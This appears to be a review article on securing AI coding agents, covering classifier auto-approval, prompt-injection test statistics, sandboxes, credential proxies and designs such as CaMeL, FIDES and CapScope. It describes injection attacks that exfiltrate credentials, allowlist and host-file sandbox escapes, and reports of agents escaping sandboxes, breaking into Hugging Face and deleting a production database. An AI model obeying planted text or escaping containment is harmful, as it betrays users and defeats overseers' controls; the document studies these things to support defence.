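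That explanation may be correct, but Yang and colleagues found a case where weighing severity causes problems. Codex's reviewer rates both how well the user authorised an action and how risky it is. Even when the request stated the limits, the reviewer approved 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised and of medium risk. Its usual justification was that the action was small or reversible. An action such as deleting a colleague's test files may matter little to the company and still not be what the user asked for.

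OpenAI does not present Auto-review as a guarantee. Its testers found ways to mislead the reviewer, and an agent can do harm inside the sandbox without any review.

### What zero successes in 720 attempts can show

Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to compare the two products' resistance to prompt injection in July 2026. Trajectory prepared 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times. Each scenario contained planted text meant to make the agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leak private data.

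| Product and model | With automatic review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The right-hand column shows that the Claude models resisted nearly all of these attacks by themselves. If each of the three faced all 720 attempts, 0.09% is about two successful attacks in 2,160. With so few successes to prevent, the test provides very little evidence of how much auto mode adds. Auto-review made a bigger measurable difference because GPT-5.6 Sol let through more attacks for it to stop.

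It is less clear how much safer Claude Code is than Codex in practice. Both used browser tools that Trajectory had built, without the protections in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. The 5.83% corresponds to 42 successes, which could have come from as few as five of the 72 scenarios.

The 0.4% upper limit on the true success rate, which is based on zero successes in 720 attempts, has the same problem because it assumes that the attempts are independent. The ten attempts at each scenario are not, since a model that detects a planted instruction once will probably do so again. If ten attempts provide no more information than one, the test amounts to 72 attempts and the limit rises to 4.1%, since (1 − 0.041)⁷² is about 0.05. In that case, attacks could work in about one scenario in 25 and the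 test would still have had a 5% chance of finding none. The realistic limit lies somewhere between the two figures, depending on how much a model's behaviour varies between attempts.

Even that limit applies only to attacks like the ones tested. Trajectory's attacks had been optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and nobody revised them to defeat auto mode. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that Johann Rehberger's attacks succeeded in 60 to 80% of runs in a small, targeted test of auto mode in August 2026. The two results are compatible because an attacker who can practise needs only one method that works.

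### Whether a model should replace human review

The best argument for replacing human review is that most people don't review very carefully. A classifier checks the two-hundredth command as thoroughly as the first, and it gives users less reason to turn off all checks. It can also catch an agent taking more access than it needs. At Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and auto mode blocked Claude when it tried to assign a role with full administrative control.

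Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This supports auto mode but is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have been doing different kinds of work, and because a model graded the harm.

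Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that a classifier is better than constant approval prompts, but notes that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's own study. He wants more independent evidence about prompt injection. He would rather run agents where they can't reach anything valuable, which is the purpose of sandboxes and limited credentials.

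Replacing human approval with a classifier is hardest to justify for people who read the approval prompts. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. That person knows which database is live and which files belong to a colleague, and the classifier may have no way to find out. An attack that gets past a shared classifier can also be used against everyone who relies on it, whereas one inattentive developer endangers their own machine.

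Users can require approval for particular commands and let the classifier handle the rest. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems. Developers seem to want this kind of selective review. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to stop when instructions were ambiguous. People are more likely to read approval prompts if they see three a day rather than 300, especially if each prompt shows exactly what the agent is about to do, such as which database it will delete.

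## Sandboxes and limited credentials

An approval system protects the user only if the person or model checking the agent's actions decides correctly. Containment limits what an agent can do, regardless of what it decides. The agent's commands run inside a sandbox, and something outside the model, usually the operating system, blocks any action beyond the sandbox's limits.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which containment would have been the only reliable protection. A researcher sent an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt looked like a colleague's routine request for help, but one of its steps told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so the model had little reason to suspect an attack, and a classifier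 that checks whether the user authorised an action could conclude that the user had. Blocking the outbound connection or preventing Claude from reading the credentials file would have stopped the theft.

The limits also have to hold against the agent itself. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task. It notes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, so a sandbox that works today may fail to contain a later model.

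### File limits and network limits

File isolation restricts which folders the agent's commands can change, and sometimes which they can read. Network isolation restricts which addresses they can contact. In Claude Code's sandbox, commands can reach the internet only through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks each requested domain against a list and prompts the user about new ones. Both limits also apply to any program that a command starts, so a setup script can't escape them by launching another script.

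Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug, and the bug report contains planted instructions to steal whatever the agent can find. The developer's cloud key is in a personal folder outside the project.

| Limits in force | Cloud key | Project code | Rest of the computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The agent can steal it | The agent can steal or damage it | The agent can alter it |
| Files only: the agent can use only the project folder | Out of reach | The agent can steal or damage it | Out of reach |
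| Network only: the agent can contact only approved sites | The agent can read it and may find an indirect way to send it | The agent can damage it and may find an indirect way to send it | The agent can alter it |
| Both | Out of reach | The agent can damage it, but can send it only to approved sites | Out of reach |

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* treats file and network isolation as both essential. If a sandbox limits only file access, the agent could still send out the company's source code and any passwords saved in the project. An agent with only network limits could alter a program elsewhere on the computer that later runs outside the sandbox, where those limits don't apply. Even using both leaves the project exposed, since the agent has to edit it.

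Sandboxes also make agents less tiresome to use. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use of Claude Code. This figure does not directly measure protection against attacks, but fewer unnecessary prompts should also reduce approval fatigue.

### Operating-system sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much they share with the host, the computer they run on. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls access to files, the network and the hardware. A flaw in a shared kernel could let a program escape its sandbox.

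| Type | What it shares with the host | Inconvenience |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | The kernel, installed programs and often read access to most files | Starts quickly, but some tools don't work inside it |
| Container | The kernel and any folders the user adds | The user has to install container software and put the project's tools inside |
| Container with gVisor | Any folders the user adds, but a separate program handles the container's requests to the kernel | Works only on Linux and takes more setting up |
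| Virtual machine (VM) | The hardware and any folders the user adds | Has to start a whole operating system, and the host's security software can't see inside |

Gemini CLI supports ordinary containers, operating-system sandboxes and gVisor, which Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* calls the strongest isolation available in the product. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a program that takes over that kernel still has to get past the software that runs the virtual machine. Docker's sandboxes are virtual machines, but anything an agent writes to a shared project folder also appears on the host. Docker's advertised claim of "no path back to the host" is therefore too strong for an agent working in such a folder.

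Anthropic chose a different type of sandbox for each of three products, including the chat service claude.ai and Claude Code. In claude.ai, Claude runs code in a temporary gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. Code in the container can't reach the user's computer, so it can do little harm there, but it also can't work on a project stored there. Claude Code uses an operating-system sandbox because developers need their own tools and can often judge whether to make an exception for a command.

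Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Most of its users can't be expected to judge shell commands, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that didn't depend on their approval. The virtual machine can access only folders the user selects, and Cowork can make a folder read-only or let the agent edit files without deleting them.

Cowork's whole agent originally ran inside a virtual machine, so Cowork was unusable if the machine failed to start. Anthropic later moved the agent loop to the host, so that Claude could still respond and help fix the problem, and left code execution inside. Anthropic says this had little effect on security, which is plausible because the virtual machine still confines the code. But in the original design, no component on the host had the authority to let a command run outside the virtual machine, and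 that may no longer be true.

Anthropic also moved local MCP servers to the host, partly because some need to work with other programs there. The servers now have the same kind of access as other software the user installs. A company that approves Cowork because it "runs in a virtual machine" therefore still has to decide which of these servers to allow.

Isolation also hides the agent from the security software that many companies run on employees' computers. This software can detect that a virtual machine is running but not what happens inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

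### Default settings in four products

Many people never change a product's settings, so their protection depends on the defaults. The table shows how four products treat shell commands.

| Product | Is the sandbox on by default? | File access in the sandbox | Network access in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (May 2026) | No | Can change the project and read most of the computer | New domains need approval |
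| Codex (June 2026) | Yes | Can change the project and temporary folders | Off |
| Cursor (October 2026) | Yes, in the recommended mode, for commands that can run in it | Can change the project and temporary folders, and read files elsewhere | Open to a built-in list of nearly 100 domains |
| Gemini CLI (August 2026) | No, unless the user has turned on automatic approval of every action | On a Mac, can change the project and a few other folders, and read widely | On a Mac, open |

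Codex has the tightest default network limits of the four. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it also answers web searches from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of opening live pages, which makes it harder for an attacker to plant text in the results. However, routine jobs such as downloading a package need approval. Cursor's list covers the common package services, so Cursor interrupts users less often, but a compromised agent has more places to send data.

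According to Google's *Gemini CLI configuration*, the sandbox is off by default but turns on when a user chooses to approve everything automatically. This exception is sensible because nobody is checking the agent's actions in that mode.

Gemini CLI's defaults now affect fewer people. On 18 June 2026 it stopped serving individual subscribers and free users, and Google directed them to its successor, Antigravity CLI, according to Google's *An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI*. Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026) reports that organisations with the right licences and customers with paid access keys can still use Gemini CLI. Google's Antigravity code editor also has a sandbox for commands, but DeepakNess's *Antigravity's new Terminal Sandboxing is here* reports that the sandbox was off by default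 when it came out.

A sandbox that restricts only writing doesn't stop an agent from reading saved passwords, so only the network limits keep it from sending them off the machine. Each of the three products still open to individuals offers a stricter setting. Claude Code users can block the agent from reading their personal folders while still letting it read the project, and OpenAI says Codex users can make chosen files unreadable. Cursor's *Run Modes* lists a mode, added on 1 October 2026, in which the agent must ask before reading most files outside the project.

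A sandbox can also be off when the user thinks it is on. If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, for example because a required program is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. For companies that require sandboxing, Anthropic provides a setting that makes Claude Code refuse instead. The sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. The agent's file-editing tools follow separate permission rules, and when Claude controls the screen, it uses the real desktop.

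Some legitimate commands fail inside a sandbox, so these products can also run commands outside it. In Claude Code these commands go through the usual permission checks, and in Cursor's recommended mode a classifier reviews them. Safety outside the sandbox therefore depends on human or automatic approval, with the weaknesses of each. Claude Code users can turn this option off and list the programs that may run outside, which is safer but requires them to know in advance which programs need this.

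### Approved sites and services

An allowlist is a list of the sites an agent may contact. Outside researchers reported a flaw to Anthropic in which planted instructions made Cowork send a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox worked as designed but didn't stop the transfer, because the allowlist had to permit connections to Anthropic for Cowork to function.

Anthropic concluded that approving a domain means approving everything a program can do there. It fixed the flaw with a proxy that passes requests to Anthropic only if they carry the session's own access token, so the agent can no longer use someone else's account.

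The same reasoning applies to longer lists of allowed domains. Cursor's list includes GitHub, GitLab and npm, which accept uploads from anyone with an account. Anthropic warns Claude Code users that allowing a domain as broad as GitHub's can let data out, and that its standard proxy doesn't inspect the contents of encrypted traffic. A company can install a proxy that does, but it then has to maintain the proxy and decide which uploads are legitimate.

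A shorter list of allowed domains is easier to manage. By default, Docker's sandboxes block web traffic unless a rule allows it, according to Docker's *Default security posture*. The University of Cambridge's *Docker Sandboxes for agentic AI* advises starting with a few domains and adding more for each project. The university keeps the list with the project's code, so a colleague sees each new domain when reviewing the change. This is a good habit as long as the agent can't apply a changed list before someone reviews it.

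An approved service can also have flaws. In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal hacking test reached the internet through a vulnerable package service they were allowed to use, then broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' abilities, and most of the activity came from a prototype it never intended to release. Ordinary coding agents are much less likely to behave this way, but nearly all of them need packages, so the package service is a common gap in the sandbox boundary.

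OpenAI has responded by requiring high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two independent sets of network controls, one at the sandbox and one at the wider group of computers. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that this code can still reach. These measures are meant to ensure that a single flaw, even one nobody knew about, no longer opens a route to the internet.

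Few developers could build all this for a laptop, but some can use a simpler precaution from Codex's cloud version. It installs packages with network access, then by default disconnects the network before the agent starts work. This suits jobs whose packages are known in advance, but is less suitable if the agent needs another one partway through.

### Files that other programs trust

Pillar Security found that programs outside the sandbox may trust and act on files the agent was allowed to write inside it. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) report this and related problems in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. They argue that an agent's blast radius includes everything it can write that the host later trusts.

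Some files in a project are therefore more dangerous for an agent to change than others. A reviewer or a test may catch an agent's mistake in the login code before the code runs anywhere important, but settings that tell an editor which programs to start may take effect before anyone has looked at them. Cohen and colleagues recommend requiring explicit approval before an agent changes such settings and, where possible, running the programs that use them under the same limits as the agent.

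Codex and Cursor already protect some of these files. Codex, for example, can't normally change its own settings folder or the project's version history folder. But designers can only list the files they know other programs on the computer trust, so Cohen and colleagues prefer rules that forbid everything the designers haven't specifically allowed.

Cursor and OpenAI fixed the flaws reported to them. Google accepted two reports about Antigravity as valid but lowered their severity because it considered the attacks hard to carry out, and it did not release a fix, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. Google argued that a developer first has to trust a malicious project or fall for some other trick. This requirement does make an attack harder, but developers often open unfamiliar projects.

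Pillar sells software that monitors this kind of activity, so it benefits if customers doubt their sandboxes, but the fixes are good evidence that the flaws were real. They also give reason to doubt that a virtual machine solves the problem, since a developer who opens the shared project folder in an ordinary editor brings the agent's files back to the host. Opening the project only inside the virtual machine, and copying out changes after reviewing them, would be safer but slower.

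Text planted by an attacker can outlast a session. Anthropic warns that an instruction saved in an agent's memory or in a project's instruction file will load again the next time the agent starts. Closing a temporary container removes most traces of an attack, but not those in a folder or memory that the next session reuses.

### Keeping credentials out of the sandbox

Running the agent in a virtual machine might not have saved PocketOS's database. The agent's deletion request would still have worked unless the sandbox had hidden the file that held the access token or blocked access to the hosting service.

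The safest credential is one the agent never receives. Codex's cloud version makes secrets available while it prepares the environment and removes them before the agent starts. An agent that needs a secret during its work can use a proxy, as the web version of Claude Code does when it uploads code to GitHub:

1. The agent's upload command presents a limited credential, made for this purpose, to a proxy outside the sandbox.
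2. The proxy checks the credential and the contents of the request, including whether the code is going to the one branch the session may change.
3. If the request passes, the proxy adds the real GitHub token and forwards it.

Planted instructions could still make the agent upload bad code to that branch, but a person can review the branch before anyone merges it into the main code. The instructions couldn't make the agent change the project's other branches or copy the GitHub token, which is never in the sandbox. Docker's sandboxes handle the Cursor login similarly. Docker says its proxy intercepts the exchange and the host manages the credentials, so the sandbox doesn't store them.

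Anthropic's experience is a reason to test such proxies thoroughly. The company reports that the widely used isolation software in its products held up, while the parts it wrote itself had flaws, including the allowlist proxy in Cowork. A credential proxy is often new code that hasn't been through the years of attacks and repairs that established software has, yet it has access to the most valuable secrets in the system.

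Some tasks need a credential that no proxy supports. That credential should cover only what the task requires, such as reading one test database, and should expire soon afterwards. A short lifetime helps mainly against theft. Whoever used Cline's npm token may have held it for more than a week, and a one-hour token would have expired by then. Expiry would not have helped PocketOS, whose agent did its damage in nine seconds, but a narrow scope would have.

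Sharing one credential among many agents undermines both sandboxes and limited credentials. Before the Hugging Face incident, many of OpenAI's research jobs used the same login for the package service. OpenAI removed that login from new jobs in early July, after agents had used it as a starting point for gaining administrator access. If each job has its own credential, the company can revoke one credential without stopping the other jobs and can see which job did what.

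### Separate identities and logs

An agent that uses its owner's account is hard to distinguish from its owner. Cowork gives each session a token with reduced permissions, and the user or company can cancel that token without affecting the user's own login. Anthropic has not settled whether agents in general should have their own identities or act as extensions of their users, and it expects the answer to be a mix of both.

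Companies have a strong practical reason to give agents their own accounts. If the agent in the Azure DevOps attack had used its own account, limited to the project under review, it would have failed to open the other wiki, and the logs would have shown that an agent, rather than the reviewer, had tried. But separate accounts take more administration, because someone has to decide what each one may do. A busy administrator may copy the user's permissions, in which case the logs would still be clearer, but the agent could open everything the user can.

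Codex can export a record of its prompts, approvals and tool results to a company's monitoring system, but this is off by default, so a company must turn it on before an incident to have these records for an investigation. OpenAI removes the text of prompts from the records unless a company asks for it, because prompts can contain source code and other sensitive data. Without that text, it may be harder to work out whether a user or a planted instruction caused an action.

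Even a complete log can be hard to interpret. Anthropic points out that when planted text makes an agent send out data, the log may show only a successful, authorised request. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool results before the model reads them, although this adds delay and misses some attacks.

Somebody also has to respond to warnings. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Staff traced it to agents in a hacking test and advised that the test could continue. OpenAI has since told its teams to pause the activity behind the most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule will sometimes interrupt harmless work. That seems acceptable in a research laboratory, but a small software company may have nobody available to answer an alert at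 night.

### Backups the agent cannot delete

The simplest backup for a coding project is version control, which stores earlier versions of the files. OpenAI advises Codex users to save their work there often so that they can undo changes in small steps. If a folder has no version control, Codex recommends starting in read-only mode. Codex's protection of the version history is also important, because an agent that could erase the history could make its other changes permanent.

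Developers usually keep databases out of version control and are supposed to keep passwords out too, so both need separate backups. The credential an agent uses for its work should not be able to delete those backups, though PocketOS's token apparently could.

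## Designs that keep untrusted text away from powerful actions

A sandbox can't stop planted instructions from making an agent misuse an ability it needs for its work, such as editing code. Some researchers therefore try to keep outsiders' text from determining what an agent does. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful effects. They assume that an attacker can fool the model, so the protection has to come from the system around it.

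### Willison's two-model pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing an assistant's work between two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but it never sees text from outsiders. The quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes work between them. Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email:

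1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it, stores it as VAR1 and tells the privileged model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the actual email to the quarantined model.
3. The quarantined model writes a summary, which the controller stores as VAR2.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

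An attacker who plants instructions in the email can spoil the summary but can't delete the inbox, because the model that reads the email can't delete anything. The controller may show the privileged model an answer from a fixed list, such as a set of categories, because ordinary software can check that the answer is on the list.

Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and the protection fails if a single programming mistake leaks outside text to the privileged model. Planted text can still deceive the user through the summary.

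In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers pointed out another gap. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, and an attacker who can write in the notes can make it return a different one. The privileged model then sends the document to the attacker without seeing the address. The attack changes a value that one of the actions uses but leaves the sequence of actions the same.

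### How CaMeL checks each action

The same researchers designed CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) to close this gap. Willison (2025) explains it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* using the example of a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a meeting reminder.

1. **Plan.** The privileged model turns the request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. The program fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder. The model writes all of this before anything opens the email.
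2. **Reading.** An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. To get the address, it gives the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools and must return something in the form of an email address.
3. **Labels.** The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) summarises. Because the address came from an untrusted email, it is untrusted too.
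4. **Policy check.** Before sending anything, the interpreter applies a rule written for that tool. It might allow known addresses and ask the user about any others.

Planted text can't add a step to the program. It can supply a false address, but the policy check should catch that. It may still be able to change what a message says, unless a policy forbids that too.

Someone has to write and maintain these policies, and a cautious policy may cause approval fatigue. CaMeL also completes fewer tasks. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) and *SecureClaw* (2026) both reran it on the AgentDojo benchmark, and *Twin Agent* used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

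| Test | Protection | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | None | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| Hu and colleagues | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0% |
| *SecureClaw* | CaMeL | 29.9% (29 of 97) | 0% (0 of 629) |

The first comparison slightly overstates the drop in completed tasks, because Hu's team gave CaMeL's planner three attempts at each task instead of the usual ten. They say the original paper reported a completion rate of about 35%. Even at that rate, CaMeL completed over 40% fewer tasks than the unprotected agent.

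AgentDojo's attacks are written in advance, so CaMeL's record of zero successful attacks on it is weak evidence by itself. CaMeL's design is a better reason to trust that result, because no rewording of an email can give the quarantined model a tool. This guarantee depends on the interpreter and the policies being correct.

CaMeL's protection also depends on there being only one agent. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that outside text can become trusted when one protected agent includes it in a request to another, because the receiving agent treats the whole request as its user's instructions. This matters for coding agents that delegate work to sub-agents. The researchers' fix sends instructions and outside data through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without protection, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0%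 with the fix. The 0.2% rate suggests that the benchmark's attacks seldom exploited this gap, but an attacker who knew about it could target it.

### Six patterns for safer agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues group both designs with four others. All six make an agent less flexible in order to limit what planted text can do.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
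| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Influence the choice, if the attacker is the one making the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of actions before it reads anything untrusted | Change the details of those actions, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model with no powerful tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get the attacker's own document misjudged |
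| Two models | A model without tools reads untrusted text for a model that has them | Corrupt the values it returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program in advance, as in CaMeL | Corrupt the values the program uses, within the policies |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence whatever the model produced before the removal |

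The researchers doubt that any general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend building agents for particular applications and combining several patterns.

For a software engineering agent, they apply only the two-model pattern. The quarantined model reads unfamiliar code or documentation and reduces it to a formal list of the functions it offers, with strict limits such as 30 characters for a function's name. An injection is unlikely to get through in this form, but the model that writes the code doesn't receive the explanations and examples, which are often the most useful part of documentation.

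### Labels that follow information

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, an older security technique that tracks where data came from and who may see it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system from Microsoft that gives each piece of data two labels. One says whether the data is trusted, and the other lists the people who may read it. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both pieces were, and only people who could read both may read it. For example,

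{Ana, Ben, Cara} ∩ {Ben, Cara, Dev} = {Ben, Cara}.

Two basic policies use these labels. An agent may take a consequential action only if trusted data alone led to the decision, and it may send data only to people on that data's list of readers.

Under the first policy, a model can do very little after reading one untrusted email, because everything it then produces counts as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing the email under a variable name, as Willison's controller does. If the model needs to know whether the email asks for a meeting, a quarantined model can answer yes or no. A policy can allow the agent to act on that answer because a single bit is too little to hold an instruction, although an attacker can still make the answer wrong.

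Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An ordinary agent without policy checks completed 84% of tasks, averaged over the benchmark's four settings, and 152 attacks succeeded. Adding the checks stopped every attack but cut the agent's completion rate to 42%. With the same checks, FIDES completed 50%, and this lead of 8 percentage points doubled to 16 with o1, a stronger reasoning model. When the researchers turned the checks off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, so hiding untrusted text from the model prevented most attacks, but the checks were needed to stop them all.

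*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves that, in a small programming language for agents, changing untrusted data cannot change any value that counts as trusted, a property called noninterference. FIDES guarantees less. It controls where secret data goes, but an observer may still learn something about that data by seeing which actions the agent takes.

### Why coding resists a fixed plan

Some tasks need the same actions whatever the data says. An assistant can forward the three latest emails to a colleague without knowing what is in them. Fixing a bug is different because each step depends on what the agent has just read. The agent that repaired the login code in the earlier example chose which files to open after it saw which tests had failed. A planner that saw only the user's request would have had to guess which files to open.

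A plan can include branches for different situations. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tried this with agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models that could react freely. Deceptive content on a page could still steer an agent into the wrong branch of a fixed plan.

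Planning ahead is probably even harder for coding. A planner can prepare for cookie banners and login pages because many websites have them, but the cause of a bug may be anywhere in a project and is usually unknown at the start. The yes-or-no answers that FIDES allows are of limited help because the agent has to know what to ask. It can ask whether a crash report mentions the payment page, for example, but the decisive clue may be a detail it didn't think to ask about.

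### Three designs tested on coding work

The *Twin Agent* experiment shows how large the drawbacks of strict separation can be. Hu and colleagues took 232 debugging tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from GitHub, and planted instructions in the reports telling agents to create or delete a file. All the agents used GPT-5.2.

| Design | Bugs fixed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
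| Ordinary agent | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Two models with no communication | 0% | 0% |
| Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0% |

The strictly separated agent fixed nothing because the model that edited the code received no information about the bug. Twin Agent lets the model that reads the report send the acting model a hint before each step, limited to 100 characters in this test. A detector screens each hint, and the acting model is told to treat it as background information. The researchers assume that 100 characters are enough to point to a faulty function but too few to persuade a strong model to do harm.

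An adaptive attack succeeded in 11 of the 232 tasks, or 4.7%. None of the 11 attacks worked again when rerun five times, but the researchers still count them as failures and say that the design offers no formal guarantee. The design costs about twice as much to run as an ordinary agent. The acting model can also read every file in the project, but the test only covered instructions planted in a bug report, not in those files.

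CapScope, presented in *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026), addresses text planted in the project itself. The harness sets an agent's permissions before the agent opens any file. A model that receives only the user's request and the project's file names predicts which files and commands the job will need. The harness turns this prediction into fixed limits and gives each sub-agent only the permissions it needs. For example, a sub-agent that runs tests can't edit code. If the test output contains a planted request to replace a security key, the sub-agent may try to do so, but the harness blocks the change.

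The researchers tested CapScope on five repair tasks, with instructions planted in five places, including the README, a skill and the output of commands. The agent carried out the planted action in three of 75 runs with CapScope and in 33 to 47 of 75 with each of the three alternatives. CapScope finished 68 repairs and the alternatives finished 68 to 72, so the protection had little effect on useful work. Five tasks are too few to show how accurate the predictions would be in a large project, where the cause of a bug may be in a file that nobody expected the agent to need.

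Bouras and colleagues state that CapScope does not keep secrets confidential, and that a sub-agent allowed to edit the login code can still be tricked into editing it badly. They also note that a permitted test command runs the project's own code, which may be malicious, so the agent still needs a sandbox.

Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft extended information-flow control to the shell in *Flowsh*. It is hard to tell from a command what it will do, so Flowsh runs each command in a sandbox, records which files it opens and which sites it contacts, and combines the labels of those files and sites. It holds any file changes in a temporary layer until the policy allows them or the user approves. It checks network requests before they leave, because they can't be undone. Flowsh also saves the labels with the files, so text from an untrusted website is still treated as untrusted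 in the next session.

The researchers ran 89 command-line tasks from a benchmark called Terminal-Bench three times each, using GPT-6.2 Sol:

| Protection | Completed with an approver | Approval requests per completed task | Completed with no approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox that allows everything | 77.5% | 9.7 | 77.9% |
| Standard sandbox | 64.4% | 10.0 | 64.8% |
| Flowsh | 67.8% | 0.4 | 61.8% |

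Cutting approval requests from about ten per task to fewer than one could greatly reduce approval fatigue. However, each sandbox in the test had to request approval for every action it could not prove safe, which is probably more often than a real product would. The simulated approver also never made a mistake. Kim and colleagues have not tested whether Flowsh's more detailed requests help real people decide correctly.

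They tested attacks separately, on office tasks such as managing email and sorting bug reports. They assumed the worst case, in which an attacker fully controls the model's output once the model has read the planted text. With no approver, all 51 attacks succeeded in the permissive sandbox, 3 of 39 in the standard one, and none of 40 with Flowsh.

Flowsh's restrictions interfered almost only with tasks that needed both untrusted text and confidential data. Without an approver, Flowsh completed only six of 27 such runs, but all 24 of the others. With an approver, it completed 21 of the 27. Willison's lethal trifecta is hardest to avoid in these tasks, so a design that blocks it was bound to interfere with them.

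Flowsh's protection depends on accurate labels. In the tests, package registries counted as trusted, so a tampered package like the altered Cline release would have counted as trusted too. Labelling the registries untrusted would close this gap but would probably bring back many of the approval requests.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Most developers can't rebuild their agent's harness, but they can choose what to connect to it. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple test for this. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

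- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should work only under supervision, such as a person's approval. The rule builds on the lethal trifecta but also covers changes the agent makes, so it applies to sabotage as well as theft. Meta's coding example is an agent that can access and alter a company's internal systems, which gives it the second and third properties. The company therefore filters everything the agent reads according to who wrote it.

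The rule is easy to remember, but it can make a risky combination look safe. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a diagram that labels the overlap of any two properties "Safe". Yet an agent that reads strangers' text and can change files has enough access for sabotage. Evoke Security (2025) objects that asking users to approve actions shifts the burden to them, which often fails. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning blindly.

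The rule also offers no protection when there is no attacker. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database apparently hadn't read anything hostile. It had only two of the properties, access to a sensitive system and the ability to change it, so the rule would have allowed it. Meta says the rule does not cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges and that it supplements least privilege rather than replacing it.

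### A stranger's bug report under each design

Suppose a stranger reports that a shop's website crashes when a customer enters a foreign postcode. The report also contains planted instructions to send out the developer's cloud key and weaken the login code. The developer asks an agent to fix the crash.

| Design | What the planted text can no longer do | What useful work the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
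| Two models | Choose an action, because the acting model never reads the report | The acting model doesn't learn what the reporter saw, except for answers from a fixed list |
| CaMeL | Add a step to the plan, or send the key to an address the policy forbids | The planner has to decide how to investigate before it has any evidence |
| Strict formatting | Reach the acting model as ordinary sentences | The acting model loses any explanation that doesn't fit the form |
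| Twin Agent | Send the acting model more than a short hint at each step | Little in tests, though the agent costs about twice as much to run |
| CapScope | Make the agent use tools beyond the permissions set in advance | The agent can't repair a file outside those permissions without asking |
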